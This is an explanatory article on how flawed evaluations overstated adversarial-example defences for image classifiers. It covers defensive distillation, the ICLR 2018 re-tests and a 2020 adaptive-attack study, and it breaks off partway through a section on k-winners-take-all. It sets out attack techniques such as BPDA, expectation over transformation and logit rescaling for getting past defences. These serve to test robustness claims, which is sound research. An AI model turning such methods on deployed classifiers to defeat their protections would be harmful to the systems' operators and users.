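# How faulty evaluations have overstated defences against adversarial attacks, and how far published defence claims can be trusted

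## How a defence is tested, and how the test can fail

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, a photograph of a car can be altered so little that a person sees no difference, yet an image classifier labels it a cat. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) was one of the early papers to describe the effect in deep neural networks. Since about 2014, researchers have published many countermeasures, known as defences. The designers of each defence test it by attacking their own model, and they publish how often it still answers correctly. Other researchers have re-tested many of these models with stronger or corrected attacks, and have often found that the true figure was a fraction of the published one, sometimes zero.

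There is no reliable figure for how often reported defences hold up when others test them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), some of whom had designed well-known defences themselves, judged in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect". In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024), Nicholas Carlini counted over 30 published defences that he had broken, and another dozen or so unpublished ones. Both accounts come from people who choose which defences to attack, and they leave out every defence that nobody tried to break. Failures are still common enough that readers need to know what a defence's published figure measures and how it can be so wrong.

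### The threat model

Calling a defence robust means little until its designer specifies which attacker it should withstand. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do.

The goal may be any wrong answer at all (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). What the attacker may do is usually a limit on the size of the change. Most of the work on images uses the max-norm, which looks only at the pixel that moved furthest:

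$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, and $\epsilon$ the perturbation bound. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, the pixels can all become lighter or darker at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. On MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small black-and-white images of handwritten digits, researchers commonly allow 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A black pixel can then rise to 0.3 and a white one fall to 0.7, and a person can still read the digit easily. Other bounds limit the number of pixels changed or the Euclidean distance between the two images.

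The strictest common assumption about the attacker's knowledge is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model, its weights and the full design of the defence. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, the principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public.

The max-norm bound is a simplification, since a real attacker has no reason to respect it. Carlini and colleagues accept this but argue that a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. A precise bound also makes a defence falsifiable. It restricts the re-tester as well, because an attack that needs a larger change than the designers allowed may be interesting but does not disprove their claim.

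The main measure of a defence is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack within the threat model's bound. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker causes the intended failure.

### From one step to many

A classifier's loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label $y$. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights $\theta$. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

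$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

There are too many permitted changes $\delta$ to try them all, so attackers use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written $\nabla_x L$. For each pixel, it shows whether a small increase or decrease in value would raise the loss, and how steeply.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

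$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The attack moves each pixel by the full $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The proposed explanation for why such a crude attack works starts from a linear model. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels and the average size of a weight is $m$, then moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. The total shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the bound on each pixel stays the same. If $m$ is 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 8/255, the score can shift by about 0.25 for a 784-pixel MNIST digit and by about 84 for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, which has 268,203 input values. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects on the score mostly cancel.

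Real networks are only roughly linear, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of both their attack and their defence:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The attacker starts from the image, or better from a random point inside the bound, computes the gradient there and moves each pixel by a small step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to its edge. The attacker repeats this from the new point, perhaps 20 or 100 times, and may run the whole procedure again from other random starts. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured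 that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out a few isolated points with much higher loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for defences.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Mądry and colleagues also showed how much the choice of attack matters. They trained one model on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and attacked it in several ways, each with the same bound of 8/255.

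| Attack on the same model | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| 7-step PGD, computed on an undefended copy | 86.0% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| 7-step PGD | 50.0% |
| 20-step PGD | 45.8% |

The model is the same in every row. If the team had tested it only with images made on the undefended copy, they could have published a robust accuracy of 86% without falsifying any number in the paper.

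The reason is a lopsidedness in the evidence. When an attack succeeds, it produces an image inside the bound that the model gets wrong, and anyone can check it. When an attack fails, the failure shows only that this attack, run this way, did not find such an image. So for any attack $A$ that stays inside the bound,

$$\Pr\left[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{for all}\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\right] \;\le\; \Pr\left[f(A(x))=y\right]$$

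where $f$ is the classifier. On the left is the model's true robustness, which nobody can usually compute. On the right is the robust accuracy that appears in the paper. A stronger attack can only bring the right-hand side down towards the left. A program with a bug that hands back the original picture untouched would give 87.3% for the model above, a perfectly valid upper bound and a useless one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, described the alternative, which is to prove a lower bound mathematically. They considered this sound but much harder, and the attempts up to then had all relied on approximations.

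A few thousand test images give an unbiased estimate of a model's average accuracy, and more images make the estimate more precise. But random sampling can easily miss the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker would search for it deliberately.

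Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap a name and a formula. They write $L(\theta)$ for the true adversarial risk, meaning the average loss on the worst permitted version of each input, and $\hat{L}(\theta, A)$ for the loss that a particular attack $A$ achieves. The difference,

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, A) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, A),$$

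is the vulnerability that the attack missed. A low measured loss can come from a low true risk or from high obscurity, and the measured loss alone does not distinguish the two. Their own re-tests found both. One defence, a denoiser that cleans each image before classification, scored 75% in their replication of its original evaluation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Under their stronger attack it scored 0%. The model that Mądry's group had trained on CIFAR-10 began at 47% and stayed about there.

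This matters more for defences than it might for other software, because a designer keeps changing the defence until the available attacks fail. The designer can end up keeping changes that only disable those attacks as readily as changes that make the defence more robust.

### Gradient masking and defensive distillation

The easiest way to stop a gradient-based attack is to disable the gradient. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Adversarial examples still exist within the bound, but the gradient no longer points towards them, so FGSM and PGD move in unhelpful directions or not at all, and the model looks secure. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) later found a form of gradient masking in seven of nine defences at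 a single conference.

The first famous case was defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed as a way of protecting almost any image classifier at the cost of some extra training. It works on the last stage of the network. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

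$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it shrinks the differences between the logits and makes the probabilities more even, while a low enough temperature puts nearly all the probability on one class.

Defensive distillation trains two networks at a high temperature. The designer trains the first at, say, $T = 100$ and runs it over the training images to collect its probabilities, which for a badly written 7 might be 60% seven and 40% one. The designer then trains a second network of the same shape on these "soft" labels, at the same temperature, and resets the temperature to 1 when that network goes into use. Soft labels carry information about which classes resemble each other, and the hope was that training on them would produce a smoother model, whose output changed little when the input changed a little.

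The results looked excellent. Papernot's team took 100 test images from each of two datasets and tried to make each model assign every image to each of the nine wrong classes, which gave 900 attempts per model. Their attack made large changes to a few pixels. It was limited to changing 112 input values per image, not by the max-norm. At temperature 100, the attack success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on unaltered images barely fell. The success rate on MNIST also fell as the temperature rose, from 91% at temperature 1 to about 25% at 5 and 1.34% at 20, much as it would with a real effect.

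Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients. Without distillation, 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient smaller than $10^{-40}$. With distillation at temperature 100, 7,908 did. They thought this explained why the defence worked, but in hindsight it was the best evidence in the paper that the attack had stopped working.

Their mathematical argument has a gap at the same place. They derived that a higher temperature makes the gradients smaller for fixed logits, and assumed that the weights would preserve this smoothness once the temperature went back to 1, though they added that this needed further formal analysis. But training changes the logits as it pushes the network towards confident answers. If softmax divides every logit by 100, the network can compensate by making its logits about 100 times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial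 Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

With two classes and logits of 10 and −100 (values from an illustration by Carlini and Wagner), the gap between the logits is 110. At temperature 100 the gap shrinks to 1.1, and softmax gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. At temperature 1 the smaller probability is about $e^{-110}$, or $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can hold is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the smaller probability as exactly 0 and the larger one as exactly 1.

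What happens to the gradient follows from one more formula. With two classes, the rate at which the larger probability $p$ responds to a change in the gap is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{T}$$

At temperature 100 this comes to about 0.0019, which is small but usable. At temperature 1 it is $1 \times 0$, exactly zero. Every pixel's gradient contains this factor, so every gradient is zero too. An attack such as FGSM or PGD uses the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the attack never changes the image. The program finishes without an error and reports that it found no adversarial example.

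An evaluator can fix this by dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax when computing the gradient. The gap between the logits returns to 1.1, the probabilities return to 0.75 and 0.25, and the gradient is usable again. This doesn't change the defended model. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order, so an image that fools the rescaled copy also fools the original.

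Carlini and Wagner made this change, along with smaller ones to how the attack chose pixels, and published the result in July 2016. Their attack made the network give the attacker's chosen wrong answer on 96.4% of MNIST images while altering 36.4 pixels on average, under 5% of the image. They confirmed that it worked at temperatures from 1 to 100, so the apparent gain in security at higher temperatures had come from the failure of one particular attack. The same modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on an undistilled network, but they point out that they had tuned it for distilled networks, so the lower figure does not show that distillation is harmful.

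In a longer paper, released in August 2016 and presented at a conference in 2017, Carlini and Wagner designed three new attacks, one for each common way of measuring distance. The attacks work directly on the logits, raising the target class's logit until it exceeds the others, so rounding in the probabilities doesn't block them. All three succeeded on every image tried, whether or not the network was distilled. Distillation made some of the changes larger. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance for a randomly chosen target rose from 0.33 to 0.60, on a scale where turning a single grey-level pixel from black to white counts as 1. Carlini and Wagner called the benefit marginal, which seems fair given the claim that distillation would make attacks nearly always fail.

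*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the method also stopped FGSM. Carlini and Wagner found that dividing the logits by the temperature did not make FGSM work, and wrote that they could not explain this. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, of which Nicolas Papernot was also an author, the attackers trained an undistilled substitute model to imitate the distilled one, ran FGSM on the substitute, and fed the resulting images to the distilled model. Whatever the temperature, FGSM failed when run directly on the distilled model but succeeded through the substitute, so the distilled model still had adversarial examples that the direct attack had missed. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) described the original method as one that attackers could now evade, and proposed a variant.

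Vanished gradients are the crudest form of masking, but gradients can also be large and misleading. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied a large ImageNet classifier trained on examples from a one-step attack much like FGSM. Its gradients were larger on average than an undefended model's (0.17 against 0.10), but they pointed the wrong way. A one-step attack assumes that the loss is nearly linear, and training had made the loss sharply curved around each image. The model had learned to spoil the attack, which was easier than resisting it. Images computed on a different, undefended model caused a 36.3% error rate, while images computed with full access to the defended model caused only 26.6%, though an attacker with more access should do at least as well. As with distillation, nobody intended to hide anything, but a designer who optimises against a weak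 test can produce masking by accident.

The practical way to test a defence is with an adaptive attack, one designed against that particular defence. The attacker works out why existing attacks fail, then changes whatever made them fail. Dividing the logits by the temperature is about as simple as an adaptive attack can be, and it raised the success rate from under 1% to over 96%. Carlini and colleagues later called any evaluation without an adaptive attack fundamentally flawed, because off-the-shelf attacks and their default settings are based on experience with earlier defences.

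Classifying adversarial examples correctly proved so hard that some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten such methods and bypassed all of them. Six were markedly weaker than their designers believed even against an attack that ignored the detector. Against adaptive attacks, which took the detector into account, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

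## Nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018

In January 2018 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, announced the papers it had accepted for that spring, including several that proposed ways to resist or detect adversarial examples. Three days later Anish Athalye, a first-year graduate student at MIT, claimed on a web page to have broken seven of these defences (Simonite, 2018, *AI Has a Hallucination Problem That's Proving Tough to Fix*, WIRED). He had done the work with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, and their paper won a best paper award that summer at ICML, another leading conference.

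In a talk, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defence papers at ICLR, out of the 337 papers listed in ML Anthology's *ICLR 2018*. They re-tested the nine that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. They left out two certified defences, which come with such proofs. They also left out ensemble adversarial training, for which Tramèr and colleagues claimed protection only against black-box attackers, who cannot see inside the model. That makes twelve, and their paper does not identify the thirteenth. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The first version of the paper reported seven of eight, and the final version added a ninth defence, which held up.

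Re-testers usually choose their own targets, but Athalye's team took every paper accepted by the conference's reviewers that made a certain type of claim. The sample is therefore close to a census of one venue in one year, which makes the failure rate of seven in nine (78%) more informative than the results of most re-tests. The sample is still small. If these papers were a random draw from all defences of their type, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 45% to 94%.

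The team also held each defence to its own threat model, so a successful attack contradicted the published claim directly.

Athalye's team used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Tramèr and colleagues had found a different kind of masking, which the network learned during one-step adversarial training. Obfuscated gradients came in three forms: shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

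### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A defence shatters gradients when one of its steps makes them nonexistent or wrong, for example because the step has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding is a clear example. Buckman and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, designed it to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow had blamed for adversarial examples. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of digits, one for each threshold, and a digit is 1 if the value exceeds its threshold. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 exceeds six thresholds and becomes 1111110000.

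A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves this code unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no slope to follow. Buckman's team knew this and wrote an attack that searched over the codes. Under that attack, an encoded model kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255. When the team also trained the model on examples from the same attack, a form of adversarial training, accuracy rose to 80%.

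Athalye and colleagues got past the encoding with a technique they called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass runs the input through every step to get an output. The backward pass goes back from the output to the pixels, multiplying the slopes of the steps, so a single zero slope makes the whole gradient zero. BPDA keeps the forward pass unchanged, but on the backward pass it replaces the step that causes this with a smooth function that approximates it.

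A made-up classifier whose input is a single pixel shows the effect. The defence rounds the pixel to the nearest tenth, giving $u$. The network then computes the score $s(u) = 10(u - 0.45)$ and outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The pixel starts at 0.42, and its correct label is "dog". The attacker may move the pixel by up to 0.05.

1. The real model rounds 0.42 to 0.4, which gives a score of −0.5 and the answer "dog".
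2. The score has a slope of 10, but rounding has a slope of 0 at this point. The true gradient is $10 \times 0 = 0$, so PGD never moves and the defence looks perfect.
3. BPDA treats the slope of rounding as 1. The gradient becomes 10, which tells the attacker to go up. A step of 0.02 takes the pixel to 0.44.
4. The real model still rounds this to 0.4, and the score has not changed. The BPDA gradient is still 10, so the attacker steps up again, to 0.46.
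5. The real model rounds 0.46 to 0.5. The score is now +0.5 and the answer is "cat".

The pixel's value has changed by 0.04, which is within the bound, and the real defence gives the wrong answer for the changed image, so the adversarial example is genuine. The false slope affected only the direction of the search.

Removing the rounding from both passes would be simpler, but it can make the attack fail. Suppose the boundary between dog and cat were at 0.41. Without rounding, the starting value of 0.42 already counts as "cat", so the attacker stops there, but the real model rounds it to 0.4 and still classifies it as "dog". Athalye's team found that replacing the step on both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding, and useless against another of the nine defences.

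Many defences clean the image with some function $g$ before an ordinary classifier sees it. Cleaning should not change the picture much, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat its slope as 1. If $\ell$ is the classifier's loss, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x\, \ell(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_u\, \ell(u)\,\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps.

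Thermometer encoding changes the format of the input, so the identity function will not do as a stand-in. For the digit at threshold $k$ out of $l$ levels, the team used

$$\hat\tau_k(x) = \min\left(\max\left(x - \tfrac{k}{l},\, 0\right),\, 1\right)$$

Rounding this number up gives the real digit. (The published formula rounds down, evidently by mistake, since that would turn every digit into 0.) The number's slope is 1 for each threshold that the pixel has passed and 0 for the others, which gave the attack a usable gradient. The encoded model's accuracy fell from 50% to 0%, and was already down to 1% at about half the bound. The version with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the model less robust. The team thought this was because the model had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist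 a stronger one.

Shattering also affected a detector by Ma and colleagues, which measured how far an image lay from its nearest neighbours inside the network, a quantity called local intrinsic dimensionality, and flagged images with unusual values. The formula is differentiable, but its gradient describes the distance to the current neighbours and no longer applies if the image moves and its neighbours change. Ma's team had tried an attack that lowered this measure while fooling the classifier, and reported that it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. These cut the classifier's accuracy to 2% at a bound of about 4/255. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

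### Random defences and expectation over transformation

Other defences added randomness so that an attacker could not know in advance how the model would process an image. Xie and colleagues resized each ImageNet picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels square, then placed it at a random position on a blank 331-by-331 canvas. A gradient computed for one size and position is correct only for that combination, so an image altered using that gradient may fail to fool the model on the next run, when the size and position are different.

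Xie's team considered attackers who knew about the randomness. Their strongest attack optimised the image against a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and the model still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had got right before the attack. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as "computationally impossible" and thought it might not converge. But there are only 12,528 combinations over all the sizes, since an image of side $r$ fits on the canvas in $(332-r)^2$ positions.

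An attacker does not need to go through them all either. Expectation over transformation (EoT), which Athalye had helped to develop in 2017, aims at the average loss over the random choices. If $t$ is a random transformation drawn from a distribution $T$, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and a handful of samples can estimate it:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\ell(t(x))\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x\, \ell(t(x))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x\, \ell(t_i(x))$$

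At every step the attacker draws $k$ new transformations, computes a gradient through each, and uses the average gradient to adjust the image. Xie's team instead attacked with a fixed set of transformations, so their image could overfit to that set. EoT reduced the accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, and the model assigned every image the wrong label the attacker had chosen. Athalye's team counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten runs.

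Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and colleagues, randomly switches off some of the neurons in each layer of the network. Dhillon's team had tested it only with a single step along the gradient, computed from a single random draw. Athalye's team first fixed a numerical fault in which the backward pass divided by numbers very close to zero, making the gradients extremely large. They then broke the defence by averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step. Accuracy fell to 9% at a bound of about 4/255 and to 0% at 8/255.

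Guo and colleagues (2018) deliberately combined both obstacles in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*. One of their methods, image quilting, rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images. Another drops pixels at random and fills the gaps in smoothly. They wrote that the strength of these defences lay in "their non-differentiable nature and their inherent randomness". Athalye's team therefore used BPDA to deal with the missing slope and EoT to deal with the randomness, and accuracy fell from over 60% to 0%.

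### Vanishing gradients and reparameterisation

Some defences carry out a long computation on the image before classifying it. Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture resembling the training data. To classify an image $x$, the defence searches for the $z$ whose picture $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, and gives the classifier that picture instead. This is meant to remove the adversarial part of the image, which a generator trained on ordinary digits should be unable to reproduce.

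The search takes many small steps from several random starting points. Each step is differentiable, so an attacker can in principle treat them all as one very deep network and backpropagate through it. But the gradient is then multiplied at every step. Over 200 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step would shrink it more than a billionfold, and a factor of 1.1 would make it nearly 200 million times larger. Samangouei's team attacked their defence in this way and put no limit on the size of the change to the image. The attack caused errors on only 30% of images for the weakest version of the model and under 5% for the strongest. An attacker with no such limit could replace a 3 with a 7, so these low figures point to a broken attack.

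Reparameterisation avoids the search. The attacker considers only images that the defence would leave as they are. If $g$ is the cleaning step, the attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ such that

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

and then adjusts $z$ instead of the pixels. Since $g$ changes nothing on these images, it drops out of the calculation. For Defense-GAN the natural choice of $h$ is the generator itself, because the closest generated picture to $G(z)$ should be $G(z)$. Athalye's team solved

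$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot a(G(z))$$

where $a$ is a penalty that gets smaller as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer, and $c$ sets its weight against staying close to the original. They started from the $z$ that best matched $x$ and took 50,000 steps, which took under a minute per image. Every attempt succeeded, with changes less than one and a half times as large on average as an undefended classifier required.

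This attack would defeat a version of Defense-GAN whose search always found the closest picture, but it failed against the real one. Even when the generator can produce an image exactly, the real search often settles on a slightly different one, and that small shift spoils the attack. The team then used BPDA, treating the whole search as the identity function on the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 55%. This is the result they counted as a partial success. They noted that the principle behind the defence gives 0% accuracy, which is a fair criticism of the idea. But Samangouei's team had published a working system, and nobody in this exchange got its accuracy below 55%.

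PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, is based on nearly the same idea. It uses a model of which images are probable, and moves each input to a more probable image nearby before classifying it. Song's team had considered an attack that computes gradients through the full procedure, but dismissed it because of vanishing gradients and the computation they require. BPDA needs neither a long backward pass nor a special choice of $h$, and it reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%. For this test, Athalye's team replaced the original probability model with a closely related one, because the replacement was available pre-trained.

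### Claimed and re-tested accuracy

The bounds of 8/255 and 4/255 in the table are max-norm bounds, and the two Euclidean bounds are on different scales. Most of the claimed figures come from Athalye and colleagues, but those for activation pruning and adversarial training come from robust-ml, an online catalogue of defences with public code.

| Defence | Dataset | Bound | Claimed | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
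| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 80% | 30% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detector) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | no accuracy figure | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.01 (Euclidean) | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 51% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 8/255 | 32.8% | 0% |
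| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (Euclidean) | over 95%, with no bound | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 16% | 15% |

The last two rows show the defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training trains the model on new adversarial examples generated throughout training. Cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues, adds examples generated on an earlier model. Attacks on both succeeded part of the time, as their designers had said they would, but Athalye's team could not push either one's accuracy much below its published figure. Na's team had claimed only 16% accuracy, partly because they had already run a strong attack on their own model. Mądry's method keeps over 70% at the same bound. An honest evaluation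 can therefore make a defence look worse than rivals that are in fact weaker. Before the re-test, a reader comparing published figures would have ranked thermometer encoding far above both.

Athalye's team said in their talk that most of these papers devoted about half their length to evaluation. The team thought the problem was that the designers had followed the usual practice in machine learning of running the model on a fixed test set and reporting the score. A defence needs to be tested with an adaptive attack instead.

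### Replies from the designers

WIRED reported some academic debate about details of the re-test but little dispute about its main message. Bo Li, one of the designers of the detector, said the attack had exposed problems "we need to take into account". Zachary Lipton, a co-author of the activation pruning paper, had not studied the analysis closely but found it plausible that attackers could evade all existing defences. Yang Song declined to comment because the work was under review at another conference, and Google declined to comment on the analysis of its paper.

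Two replies concerned what the papers had claimed. The designers of the detector told Athalye's team that they had meant it only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. The team reported this but kept the paper in, because the designers had also argued that the detector was hard to evade. Without it, the count would be six of eight. The designers of the input transformations pointed out that quilting might hold up better against an attacker who lacked full details of the process, and Athalye's team conceded this in a footnote. The abstract states its main results for black-box and "gray-box" attackers, who know less than a white-box attacker. The 0% is therefore fair evidence against the white-box claim but weaker evidence against the claims in the abstract.

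Another objection was that several defences had more than one part and the re-test had broken the parts separately. Athalye and colleagues accepted this but replied that combining weak defences does not usually produce a strong one unless there is reason to think each covers the other's weakness. Four of the designs also had versions with adversarial training, which the team mostly did not test. They did test the combination for thermometer encoding, where it was worse than adversarial training alone, and for PixelDefend, where it was no better. The missing cases matter for some headline claims. The robust-ml catalogue lists 86% for random resizing and 70% for PixelDefend, both well above the figures in the table.

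The team acknowledged that their re-test could have been wrong. Only four of the nine papers had complete public code at the time, so the team relied on their own reconstructions for the others. To guard against mistakes, they first reproduced the original results with the original, weaker attacks, then showed their findings to the designers and released all their code. In their acknowledgements, they thank designers from five of the seven broken defences for discussions.

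### Five warning signs

In each failed evaluation the attack had stopped working without anyone noticing. Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make an evaluator suspect this:

- **A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.** Many small steps should find anything that one large step can find. If they do not, the iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.** Thermometer encoding showed this sign in its own paper: the model scored 80% under the white-box attack but only 67% on images made for a different model.
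- **An attack with no limit on the change succeeds less than 100% of the time.** Defense-GAN showed this, and so did the detector.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** The suggested check is to try 100,000 or more random points within the bound.
- **A larger bound does not raise the success rate.** An attacker with more room should do better.

The first version of the paper listed only four of these signs, omitting the one about larger bounds. It also said that every gradient-masking defence known to the team showed at least one sign. The final version instead says that the signs may not cover every case. A defence that shows none of them could therefore still have masked gradients.

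RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, later made the three forms of obfuscated gradient grounds for exclusion. Its entry rules, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, require models to have generally non-zero gradients, no randomness when they run, and no optimisation loop. Its maintainers explain that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, but they allow an exception for defences with provable guarantees.

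## Thirteen defences re-tested in 2020

After the ICLR 2018 re-tests, designers of defences knew about gradient masking, and many began to run adaptive attacks on their own models. Athalye and colleagues had said that an evaluator should design such an attack only once the defence is final, and should rethink it if the defence then changes. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defences with an adaptive test had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences to find out whether the published figures had become reliable. They circumvented all thirteen, pushing accuracy well below the published figures, though not always to zero. Most of the defended models proved no more robust than a baseline without the defence.

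Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry chose defences that clearly illustrated some idea and had been accepted at one of three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. If two defences shared an idea or looked likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They published results for every defence they originally picked, so they did not hide any that held up. But the list was hand-picked, unlike the near-census of ICLR 2018 defences, so thirteen failures out of thirteen is not an estimate of how often defences fail.

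The 2020 study's abstract describes all thirteen papers as attempting an adaptive evaluation, but its more detailed account identifies three with no explicit one. The other ten failures are more interesting because the designers had mostly followed the 2018 advice and still reached the wrong conclusion.

### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to destroy the gradient on purpose. Most networks pass the outputs of each layer through a simple function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Xiao's team replaced ReLU with a function that keeps only the $k$ largest outputs of the whole layer:

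$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the most robust version, $k$ was a tenth of the layer. Suppose two neurons have outputs of 0.501 and 0.500, and the first takes the last place in the top $k$. A tiny change to the image can reverse their order. The first neuron's output then drops from about 0.5 to 0, and the second's jumps from 0 to about 0.5. This changes the next layer's input, and perhaps which of its neurons are in the top $k$. As a function of the image, the network is therefore made up of a huge number of small pieces with jumps between them.

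Xiao and colleagues knew about BPDA, which uses a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. They argued that it would fail here because they knew of no smooth stand-in for the whole network, and the errors of any stand-in for a single layer would build up from layer to layer. Under PGD and several other gradient attacks, their adversarially trained model kept 50.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of about 8/255, compared with 43.6% for the same training with ReLU. They also looked for one of the 2018 warning signs, a black-box attack that beats the white-box ones, and did not find it.

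That check was reliable only if the black-box attack was strong. Xiao's team had used transfer attacks, which make adversarial images on a separately trained network and then try them on the defended one. Such images often fail because two networks can differ greatly internally even if they share a design. The team had not tried attacks that query the defended model itself.

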